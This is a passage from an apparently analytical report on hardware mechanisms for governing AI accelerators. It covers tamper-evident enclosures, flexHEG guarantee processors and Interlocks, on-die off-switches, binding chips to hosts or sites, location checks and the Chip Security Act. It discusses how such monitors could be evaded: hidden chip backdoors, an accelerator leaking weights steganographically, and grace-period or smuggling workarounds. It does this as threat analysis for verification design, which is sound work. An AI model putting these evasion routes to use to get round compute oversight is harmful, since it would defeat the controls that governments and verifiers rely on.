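Sealing a package in the factory helps only if its contents are what they should be, which is very hard to check once the chip is finished. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, spread across dozens of layers, without destroying it. An inspector could in theory record one layer with a scanning microscope, remove it and continue with the next, but they are unsure whether even this is feasible. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so an inspector who destroyed dozens of chips and found nothing wrong would still have no guarantee about the ones in use.

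The tiny features that stop an operator from altering a chip also stop an inspector from checking it. This considerably weakens the case for drawing the boundary at the package when the verifier is a rival state, which has no reason to trust the manufacturer.

How useful sampling would be depends on the kind of cheating. If every chip in a production run contained the kind of backdoor that Ansari worries about, destroying one chip to inspect it could be enough, provided the inspectors recognised the backdoor. If the backdoor was in the approved design, though, the chip would match that design, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Sampling also constrains schemes that need many altered chips, but it is nearly useless when one is enough, for example a chip that joins a group of accelerators that trust each other and leaks their unencrypted data.

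Inspectors can reliably image single-layer semiconductors with much larger features than leading-edge chips, but Harack and colleagues expect chips that simple to perform worse. Watching the manufacturing process could allow verification without this loss of performance. However, it would expose the trade secrets of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, and their governments would probably resist. Harack and colleagues instead emphasise putting simpler, mutually trusted hardware around the accelerator, so that nobody has to trust the accelerator itself. This requires a tamper boundary larger than the package.

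The Graphcore design reduces the danger that somebody kept a copy of the key, but it can't reveal an extra circuit in the silicon. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that attackers controlled manufacturing and assembly once the design was final, including the steps that load firmware and secrets. Their root of trust therefore generated its own secret at the end of manufacturing, so the factory didn't have to supply one.

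### An off-switch repeated ten thousand times

Petrie's embedded off-switch, from September 2025, relies much more on the die than on the package around it. It uses thousands of small, independent circuits called "security blocks". Each block sends a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The block tops up its allowance when it receives a valid licence for that nonce, and halts its piece of the chip's work when the allowance runs out. That piece could be as simple as sending data left or right depending on one bit of its address, but the chip's results are wrong if it stops.

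The nonce prevents an owner from using one licence twice. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authorizer would issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10^-25.

The blocks would take up very little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. At that size, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100 and about 0.12% of the 336 billion in a Rubin.

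Repeating the blocks so many times is meant to reverse an attacker's usual advantage of having to find only one weakness. To use the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Disturbing the power supply would also be less likely to work, because the blocks could make their checks at random times and reset their allowances if they detected interference. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion; defending against states is a more ambitious goal. The aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the adversary could spend at most $100,000 per chip.

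Having many copies of the block helps only against attacks that must be repeated on each copy. A mistake in the logic would be present in every copy, and anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could license every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several kinds of block. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each monthly licence has to contain the 50 bits that the block specifies. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded them all might know half of the secret. They would then have to guess about 25 bits to fake the next licence, which would take around a year at one guess per second. The disadvantage is that this block, unlike the main design, contains a secret worth extracting.

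Petrie did not build a chip or a trial circuit for this design, so nobody has measured how well the blocks resist an attack. The security also depends on routing every useful data path through several blocks, which someone would have to confirm by auditing the chip's layout. A faulty block could stop a chip that has a valid licence. A smaller problem is that the nonces have to leave the data center. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes, and an operator with an isolated network might object to either amount. Even if NVIDIA adopted the idea tomorrow, new chips would take years to design and longer to replace the ones already in use.

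For a licence rule, the off-switch would make the die the main boundary and the package an extra layer of protection. The off-switch wouldn't protect the weights in HBM or show what a licensed chip was computing.

### Sensors and monitors inside the package

A package that only resists tampering gives a remote verifier no warning when the resistance fails. Petrie and Aarne suggest an enclosure based on a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from tiny random variations in a material. Opening the enclosure would disturb the material, so the device could no longer produce the right key. They note that an enclosure could contain a single chip, but designers would have to adapt existing technology to the accelerator's shape and high heat output. This is particularly difficult for a lid because the heat has to pass through it.

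Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, propose an "active" interposer, whose own circuits would monitor messages between chiplets and enforce rules about which memory each chiplet may use. The chiplets would need no changes. This could suit governance quite well, since the interposer lies on the path between the compute dies and their memory, where a device like Petrie and Aarne's Interlock would have to sit to log everything. But the paper surveys and argues for the approach without reporting measurements from a working accelerator, so someone would still have to show that such a monitor could keep up with 22 terabytes per second.

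*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a working sensor that relies on the power network shared by all the chiplets in a package. A physical change to the interposer or a chiplet slightly changes the network's impedance, which is how strongly it opposes a changing current. The sensor was built on an AMD FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reprogram, with three programmable chiplets and HBM in one package. One chiplet held 32 monitoring blocks, each of which can draw current at a chosen frequency and measure the effect on the voltage. A verifier then compares the results with a reference from when the package was known to be good.

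The sensor could distinguish a design that used 129 of the interposer's lines between two chiplets from one that used 133. It also detected a small malicious circuit on a neighbouring chiplet, while a repeat measurement of the clean version stayed within the normal range. In another test, it detected a changed circuit layout two chiplets away, even though the circuit's function was the same. To stop an attacker replaying an old, clean measurement, the verifier would choose a random combination of current sources, sensors and frequencies each time.

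These results are encouraging for a sensor that needs no extra hardware on an FPGA, but they don't yet show that it would work as a tamper seal. Monfared and colleagues simulated tampering by reprogramming the chip, rather than by opening a package and interfering with its wiring. An ordinary accelerator can't be reprogrammed in this way, so its maker would have to include the sensors in the design. The reference measurement would also have to remain valid while the accelerator ran hot for years, or the sensor would raise false alarms. Any flaw already present at the time of the reference measurement would look normal.

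Operators might also object to impedance sensing. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that measuring impedance while a neighbouring chiplet is working could enable side-channel attacks on that chiplet. A sensor meant to reassure a foreign verifier could then be used to spy on the operator's computations, so the operator would want strict limits on when the sensor runs and what it reports.

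## The board with its memory, power and connectors

Much of what a sealed package leaves under the operator's control is a few centimetres away on the same board. A tamper boundary around the board encloses the regulators that power the accelerator, the chips that store its firmware and the source of its clock signal. It also has room for a second, much simpler processor to monitor the accelerator. FlexHEG, the most detailed design for governed accelerators, depends on such a processor.

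### What moves inside

Voltage regulators convert the board's incoming supply to the low voltage that the accelerator needs. If they are inside the boundary, the operator can still cut or disturb the supply to the board but can't reach the wiring next to the chip. A meter outside the boundary shows only a smoothed total of the power drawn by everything on the board. The microcontroller that checks for revoked firmware on some NVIDIA systems would also be out of the operator's reach. A board also has space for the battery-backed clock that some time-limited licences use. On cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package, the boundary would enclose the memory too.

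The operator still controls whatever comes in through the connectors. But a board has only a few connectors, while a package has thousands of contacts on its underside, so drawing the boundary at the board gives designers far fewer connections to filter and monitor.

Some cryptographic coprocessors are plug-in cards that already seal a processor, memory and clock inside one tamper-responsive casing. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that protecting a GPU in the same way would need a casing that lets out much more heat and accommodates more extensive or delicate connections, with sensors that stay accurate at higher temperatures.

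### How flexHEG works

FlexHEG puts the accelerator, a guarantee processor and an Interlock in one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor controls which data and instructions the Interlock passes to the accelerator. In the basic version that Petrie and colleagues describe, every accelerator has its own enclosure and guarantee processor, although several could share one of each.

When one accelerator in a training run sends its results to another, the data arrives at the second enclosure encrypted. The Interlock there decrypts it and confirms which device sent it, and the guarantee processor checks whether the rules allow the receiving accelerator to use it. If they do, the data goes through. The receiving accelerator's results leave by the same route. They carry an updated count of operations and are encrypted so that only approved devices can read them. If a result would take the run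 over its limit, the Interlock holds it back. The guarantee processors also exchange the encryption keys, so they can identify which devices belong to the cluster.

Dalrymple (2025), who originated the design, writes in *flexHEG* that it must satisfy both the hardware's owner and the governing authority. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware will never spy on or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware is installed later, and the authority must be able to trust that it will not run forbidden computations, no matter what the owner tries.

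The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, so its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Simplicity conflicts somewhat with performance, because rechecking even 1/192 of a Blackwell's work would take more than ten trillion operations a second, and inspectors can reliably image only simple chips. Petrie and Aarne accept that a slower processor could work. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't falsify a certificate, but its chip might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

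The rules are software. A guarantee processor accepts a new version only if enough parties on a fixed list have signed it, for example five governments out of seven, and an update can change the list. Petrie and colleagues suggest the accelerator could stop unless it receives an update every three months or so. Dalrymple would like to allow updates as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an emergency, but this would make the owner depend much more on whoever signs them. Updates can arrive over a one-way link, so an isolated data center wouldn't have to send anything out.

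The enclosure contains sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical resistance changes if somebody breaks it. A battery keeps them working when the main power is off. In the 2024 design, the tamper response also goes off if the battery fails while the main power is off, so neglecting the battery could destroy a working accelerator. Putting the battery outside the enclosure would let technicians replace it. Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

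The way to disable the accelerator depends on who builds the enclosure. A chipmaker could scatter microscopic fuses throughout the die. A company that adds enclosures to finished accelerators can't do that and would need a component on the board that damages the chip electrically.

Dalrymple would also have the enclosure emit electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to mask any signals that leak out. Dalrymple argues that every volume has a surface, so engineers should be able to list all the ways information could cross it and block each one. But Dalrymple is less confident about defending hardware against physical attacks than about eliminating exploitable bugs in software. The surface argument shows at most that a perfect enclosure is possible in principle. A real enclosure has to let in power and data and let out more than a kilowatt of heat.

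### Four places for the Interlock

Petrie and Aarne describe four possible places for the Interlock, and only the last is on the board, outside the accelerator's package. The speeds in the table are for an H100.

| Position | What passes through it | Speed it must match | What a delay would slow | Possible on existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the die | Whatever the chipmaker routes through it, including memory traffic | Up to about 3,000 GB/s | Memory access | No, it needs a new die |
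| Chiplet beside the die | Memory traffic or outside links, depending on the wiring | 128 to 3,000 GB/s | Memory access, if it is on that path | No, it needs a new package |
| Part of the HBM | All memory traffic | About 3,000 GB/s, shared among the stacks | Memory access | No, but one design could suit several makers' future accelerators |
| Separate relay | Traffic in and out of the package | 900 GB/s for NVLink, 128 GB/s for PCIe | Communication with other devices | Yes, if the relay can fit into the existing connections |

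An Interlock closer to the die can access more data but must work much faster. It also goes out of date sooner. Between the H100 and Rubin, memory speed rose about sevenfold, NVLink speed fourfold and PCIe speed only twofold.

NVIDIA might be able to build a partial on-die version without new silicon. Its accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, at least one of which has full access to the memory controllers. A firmware update could add some governance logic to these processors, but outsiders would have to trust a closed design.

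*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath the HBM stacks. It would observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots and check random samples of the computation. HBM is hard to make and every leading accelerator uses it, so an operator would struggle to find a substitute without the chiplet. Speed is a serious obstacle, though. Rubin has eight stacks, so a chiplet under each would have to handle about 2,750 gigabytes per second, almost as much as an entire H100's memory bandwidth. Each chiplet would also monitor only an eighth of the memory, so the chiplets would have to share information to reconstruct what the accelerator was doing.

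A relay is the easiest version to retrofit, and a related device suggests that it could be fast enough for PCIe. Wang et al. (2025) built ccAI, a prototype security system that processes PCIe traffic for several kinds of accelerator. It reduced performance by 0.05% to 5.67% when running large language models. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate 1% to 2% in extra costs normally and 5% if regulations required it. But ccAI isn't a flexHEG device, and the result doesn't show that a relay could keep up with NVLink, which is seven times as fast as PCIe on an H100. Traffic could bypass a PCIe-only relay by using NVLink. The network card could serve as the relay for traffic between servers.

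Anyone who diverts accelerators before they are retrofitted with guarantee processors gets unrestricted chips, unless each chip works only when paired with a specific guarantee processor.

### The accelerator as a black box

The main reason to put the Interlock outside the package is that the verifier wouldn't need to understand or trust the accelerator. The Interlock monitors the accelerator's inputs and outputs, and the guarantee processor can check a sample of the results. NVIDIA could keep the workings of its chip secret, and a rival state wouldn't have to rely on NVIDIA's claims about the chip. The same guarantee processor could also work with other companies' accelerators.

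The guarantee processor needs to recheck only a small share of the results. If it rechecks one in 192, chosen at random, an accelerator that falsified 100 results would have about a 41% chance of being caught, and one that falsified 574 would have about a 95% chance. These odds assume that the accelerator can't predict which results will be checked.

The accelerator could get around this by doing all its declared work correctly, so that it passed the guarantee processor's checks, and doing undeclared work as well. The undeclared work would be useful only if its results got out through the Interlock, perhaps hidden in ordinary traffic. If an accelerator could hide one bit in every million that it sent over a 900 GB/s link, it could send out about 0.9 megabytes of hidden data per second, enough to pass on a 70-gigabyte model in less than a day. The receiver would need to know how to extract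 the hidden bits, but a manufacturer that planted a function for this in one chip could plant it in all of them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem at the edge of a data center. The device it describes overwrites the parts of each message header that a sender can freely choose, using random numbers that the operator and verifier generate together. It also changes the timing of messages, since a sender could encode information in the gaps between them. An Interlock could use both methods, but neither removes a signal hidden in the content itself. For that, the verifier has to repeat the computation and confirm that it produces exactly the same output, which is difficult because AI computations don't always give identical results when repeated.

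The black-box argument is also weaker for anything the Interlock can't observe directly. A relay on the board can request data from the accelerator's memory, but the request goes through the accelerator, which could return false data. An HBM chiplet avoids this by monitoring the memory directly. No Interlock can stop an accelerator from containing a hidden off-switch that responds to a pattern in ordinary-looking data. An operator that buys its chips from a rival's companies may worry more about this than about the verifier.

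Someone also has to design and manufacture the guarantee processor. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust because, according to a survey they cite, no single technique for verifying chip design and production gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. MIRI also leaves the accelerators untrusted and guards the links around them, but for a whole data center.

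I expect the black-box approach to work reasonably well for rules such as a limit on operations, because useful cheating requires moving a lot of data.

 It is less convincing for protecting model weights, since a slow leak could be enough.

### Getting 1,200 watts out

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, from an area of a few square inches. Removing that heat is the hardest practical problem for an enclosure, because a wall that blocks tools also tends to trap heat. Petrie and Aarne describe placing the wall either between the chip and the metal plate that cools it or around both.

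A wall between the chip and the cold plate has no openings, but all the heat has to pass through it. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated the effect of a copper wall 2 centimetres thick on a 700-watt chip. The temperature difference across a wall is PL/(kA), where P is the power passing through it, L is its thickness, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area. For a die of 820 square millimetres, the difference is 42 °C, so the chip would be at 62 °C if the outside of the wall were at 20 °C. A B200 produces more heat but spreads it over two dies. If each die is also 820 square millimetres, the difference falls to about 36 °C.

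Those temperatures are manageable, but solid copper can't detect tampering. Ordinary plastic conducts heat roughly 2,000 times worse than copper, so a plastic film a hundredth of a millimetre thick would raise the temperature about as much as the copper wall does. A sensor mesh on plastic film would therefore be very hard to fit between the chip and the cold plate. The calculation leaves out the joints between layers, which would make the chip hotter, and the sideways spread of heat through the copper, which would make it cooler.

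If the wall goes around both the chip and its cooling equipment, air or water has to carry the heat out through it. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10 °C takes about 6,000 litres of air per minute or 1.7 litres of water per minute. Water can therefore pass through the wall in a pair of narrow pipes, whereas air needs large vents.

Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air vents with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio signals inside the enclosure could detect changes in the foam's shape. The prototype they cite for this kind of sensing had been tested only with metal probes, so it isn't clear how well it would detect anything else.

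With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar barrier inside them. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the operator's coolant through a heat exchanger at the wall. The closed loop is better for security because it gives the operator no opening into the space around the chip. However, it needs room for a heat exchanger, and if the pump is inside, nobody can repair it without opening the enclosure.

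The operator still controls the coolant outside the enclosure. If unusual temperatures trigger the tamper response, a failure in the building's cooling plant could set it off on thousands of boards at once. Designers could reduce this risk by having heat alone shut the accelerator down temporarily, and disabling it permanently only on stronger evidence of tampering.

### A board can hold more than one accelerator

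How much a board boundary covers depends on the product. In many H100 servers, each accelerator is on its own small module, and eight modules plug into a larger board. Sealing one module protects one accelerator and leaves the host CPU outside. NVIDIA's GB200 board holds one CPU and two accelerators, so the same kind of boundary encloses all three, and breaching it would give an attacker two accelerators. An NVL72 rack would contain 36 of these enclosures, each of which would have to dissipate at least 2,400 watts of heat.

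The GB200 layout helps with signed records of what an operator ran, because the boundary encloses the host processor along with the accelerators. With an H100 module, the host would need separate protection.

But the CPU also runs the operator's software. The enclosure prevents the operator from physically altering the CPU, but it doesn't make the software trustworthy. The instructions that the CPU sends to the accelerators wouldn't pass through an Interlock at the edge of the board. Designers would need to put a second Interlock on the very fast link between the CPU and the accelerators, or rely on secure boot and attestation to control what the CPU runs.

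Although the two accelerators share a board, data sent between them over NVLink leaves the enclosure and comes back, because their NVLink connections run to switches elsewhere in the rack. That data needs encryption just as it would if the accelerators were on separate boards.

### Prototypes and development time

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete flexHEG device, with a guarantee processor, an Interlock and a tamper-responsive enclosure around a frontier accelerator. The published work covers individual parts.

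In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept that used open-source designs and off-the-shelf components costing less than $5,000 per unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and didn't expect it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype was taking detailed power measurements from outside the accelerator, but a device that only measures power can't block data or instructions as an Interlock would.

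In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Sencan (2025) showed that a destructive tamper response could permanently disable an older NVIDIA GPU. According to a job advertisement by jonathan h, the company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that prevent even nanometre-scale changes to chips, though an advertisement is weak evidence that they can do this. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed these enclosures and HBM chiplets among proposed solutions.

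Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 how much work an outside group would need to do to build flexHEG around a modified network card:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a survey of existing hardware | 12–44 |
| Verified record of each computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 4 for basic rules, at least 10 more for sophisticated ones |

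This adds up to 42 to 92 person-years, or a little more, before the work of combining the parts. Petrie and Aarne put the budget at $10 million to $100 million, which is small next to the cost of a large data center. The enclosure in this plan only has to reveal tampering. Building one that could stop a state in open breach would be a separate and much less certain project.

They expected deployment within two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate with current accelerators, and hoped to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks very optimistic. If integration proves difficult, chipmakers would have to build flexHEG into new products. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for the design changes and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to replace the old ones in frontier development. A chipmaker that started at the end of 2026 would finish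 the transition between 2030 and 2034.

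## Binding an accelerator to its host or site

Sealing a board protects its contents wherever the board is, but it doesn't stop someone from smuggling the whole board out of a data center. Binding makes an accelerator work fully only with a particular host, rack or site. If someone moves the accelerator elsewhere, it becomes useless, or the verifier can at least tell that it has gone.

Binding still needs a tamper boundary around the component that does the checking, but that boundary can be small. If binding worked perfectly, a sealed package could provide some of the control over movement that would otherwise require a guarded building.

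### Four forms of binding

Mechanical binding attaches the accelerator to other parts so firmly that separating them is slow and risky. NVIDIA's GB200 board works somewhat like this, whereas technicians can swap H100 modules. Specialist repair shops can remove soldered chips, so soldering mainly makes removal more expensive and more likely to cause damage. Mechanical binding also doesn't alert anyone outside the building when a chip is removed.

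In cryptographic pairing, the accelerator permanently stores the public key of its host when the two are installed together. At every startup it sends the host a random number, which the host signs with a private key kept in its own root of trust. If the signature is wrong, the accelerator does not start or runs very slowly. Enforcement is immediate and needs no outside connection, so pairing would suit an isolated data center. However, the host's key needs physical protection too, because anyone who copied it could make a second host that all the paired accelerators would accept.

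A periodic licence relies on an outside authorizer. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on each chip that stops the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence for that specific chip. An early version could reach exported chips as a firmware update, with the chip's operating licence linked to the terms of its export licence. To bind the chip to a server as well, the authorizer could keep a registry of which accelerators belong in which server and renew a licence only if signed reports from the accelerator and its host matched the registry.

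Location checks tie the accelerator to a place by measuring how long a signed reply takes to reach the verifier's server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also concludes that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap.

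### How precise is a location check?

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. Since the signal must travel out and back, a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from within 150t kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the chip is usually much closer than this.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. It is harder to show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, because the border is only about 150 kilometres from the city. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about one millisecond. Ordinary network delays could easily use that up, and the chip also needs time to sign its reply, so a chip that really is in Hanoi could fail the check.

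Telling one building from another would require timing accurate to about a microsecond, in which light can travel 150 metres and back. The verifier would need its own device in the building and an accelerator that could answer almost instantly. It would also have to ensure that nobody moved the device along with the accelerators. A check over the internet can therefore bind a chip only to a region, not to a hall.

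### What happens when the accelerator moves

The table below follows an accelerator shipped to a prohibited country. It assumes that the registry lists the accelerators, host and network cards in each server, and that the location check only informs the verifier.

| Form of binding | Accelerator alone | With its board | With its whole server | With its whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldered to its board | Works if it survives removal | Works | Works | Works |
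| Paired with a host key | Doesn't work | Works only if the host is on the same board | Works | Works |
| Licence tied to a registered server | Stops when the licence expires | Stops when the licence expires, because the network cards no longer match | Works until the authorizer learns of the move | Works until the authorizer learns of the move |
| Location check | Works, but replies late or not at all | Works, but replies late or not at all | Works, but replies late or not at all | Works, but replies late or not at all |

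The type of board matters for pairing. An H100 module leaves its host behind, while a GB200 board brings the host with it.

Licences have an advantage over pairing even when the whole server moves. If investigators discover the shipment six months later, the authorizer can shut down the accelerators by not renewing their licences, but an accelerator that checks only for its host can't be shut down this way.

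A location check is the only one of the four that gives the same result however much equipment moves. But a missing reply is ambiguous, because an accelerator also stops replying when it breaks or goes into storage. Making licence renewal depend on a successful location check would solve much of this problem. The accelerator would then stop in all four cases once its current licence expired, so a 30-day licence would give a smuggler at most 30 days of use.

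### When the host moves too

Pairing an accelerator with its host does not stop a smuggler who takes both. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips inside, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

Criminal cases also involve complete machines. Fortune (2026) describes an alleged attempt to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and another to smuggle 50 separate H200s. Pairing might have made the H200s useless, but it would not have affected the supercomputers. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty.

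These cases don't show how often smugglers move whole servers, but the quantities are large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. If half of that median had arrived in complete servers, the equivalent of 330,000 H100s would still have worked despite host pairing.

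Designers could make the bound unit larger, for example by pairing each accelerator with the switches in its rack. A smuggler would then have to move the whole rack. An NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne, but manufacturers already deliver racks fully assembled, and a group that can move billions of dollars' worth of servers can probably move racks. Even binding accelerators to a whole hall might not prevent smuggling if the hall were built inside a shipping container.

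An accelerator could instead require replies from, say, at least 500 of 1,000 listed neighbours, so smuggling a few racks would be pointless. The accelerator would have to time the replies to exclude neighbours left behind in the original building. This might work against theft or small diversions, but not against an operator who moves the entire cluster.

An accelerator has to be bound either to a unit too large to ship easily or to a place. Location checks bind it to a place without requiring a bigger enclosure, as long as the signing key can't leave the chip.

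### Repairs, resale and spare parts

Most people who move an accelerator are technicians replacing a broken part, and binding makes that work harder. Suppose 5% of the accelerators in a 10,000-accelerator cluster fail each year. The operator would have to replace and pair 500 a year, or about ten a week. Host failures would be worse because they affect working accelerators. If 3% of the cluster's 1,250 eight-accelerator servers lost their host processor each year, about 300 working accelerators would be stuck without the host they were paired with.

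Soldering an accelerator to its host board makes repair harder, because one faulty part can turn the whole board into scrap. Cryptographic pairing is easier to repair if someone can authorize a new pairing. The replacement accelerator and the host would both identify themselves to the authorizer, which would check that neither was already in use elsewhere and sign the new pairing. The accelerator would then discard its old pairing.

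A smuggler with loose accelerators would also want them re-paired. The authorizer could require a location check before every re-pairing and ask the operator to return failed accelerators before receiving more spares. It could also limit the number of unpaired spares. A limit of 2% would allow 200 in a cluster of 10,000, so 200 accelerators could disappear before anyone had to explain a missing pairing.

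Operators will not want to leave a server idle while they wait for authorization. An accelerator could run for three days in an unfamiliar host before it needed authorization, but its timer would have to keep counting across restarts. Otherwise, an operator could extend the grace period indefinitely by rebooting every three days. A site could instead pair its accelerators with a key that all its hosts can use. Technicians could then swap parts freely within the site, but a smuggler who took one host could use it to run any of the site's accelerators elsewhere.

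Pairing also makes resale difficult, because a used accelerator is worth little if the buyer can't get it re-paired. The authorizer can therefore effectively block resale. It also has to know who owns each chip, which is why CNAS wants ownership tracking alongside on-chip mechanisms. A location check interferes much less with repairs, since a technician can replace the host without moving the accelerator. However, the registry has to record a legitimate sale, or the buyer will appear to have smuggled the chip.

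### Location checks in late 2026

Governments and chipmakers have taken location checks further than the other forms of binding. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a centralized system that sends timed signals, or "pings", to the chips, with inspectors following up suspicious results in person. CSET considers this more robust than inventory software, video inspections, having owners mail chips in, or locating chips remotely by other means. Pings also cost less than inspections and scale better.

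CSET endorses the system cautiously. It expects the system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that significant shortcomings limit its value and have received too little attention. Leads are useful only if someone can investigate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

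CSET would let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It wants a single organisation to know each chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers that send the pings, because a chipmaker might have a conflict of interest.

The main legislation is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House version that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

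The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 doesn't necessarily require pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose from about four options, including periodic audits. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness if audits are the only mechanism, because an operator that had lent out chips could put them back before the inspection. Pings at unpredictable times would make that much harder.

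The Act had not become law by early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico).

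The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act and used to design chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA was more positive in private. In the interview, published on 12 November, he said the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

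Foster is hardly neutral, but NVIDIA's own products support much of his account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can indicate which country a chip is in. The software was originally optional for customers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

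This makes it hard to call location tracking infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. A better objection is that it is untested against operators who try to deceive it, since a tool that works for willing customers may not work against them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses both signal delay and data from the server. The delay is more trustworthy because the operator controls the server. Nvidia also supplies the tool as well as selling the chips, contrary to CSET's advice about who should run the checks.

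Trade associations want proof that location verification works at a global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that could provide the proof. A gradual rollout like the one CSET recommends seems a reasonable answer to both sides.

Tech Policy Press objects that a location check can't distinguish a GPU in Singapore running services for a US company from one there that belongs to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Better timing can't fix this. Binding can keep an accelerator in an approved building, but it doesn't restrict who uses it over the internet.

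The Act is mainly about detecting diversion. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This revives an idea he described to Reuters before the Act was introduced, that regulators should both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting.

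## The server: host processor, management controller and firmware

Binding can keep an accelerator in an approved server, but the operator still decides what it computes through the host processor, which sends it code and data. A tamper boundary around the server encloses the host processor and its memory, the network cards, the drives and the baseboard management controller (BMC). Each of these has its own firmware, often from a different company. The boundary also encloses eight accelerators in many H100 and B200 servers, and four in a GB200 tray.

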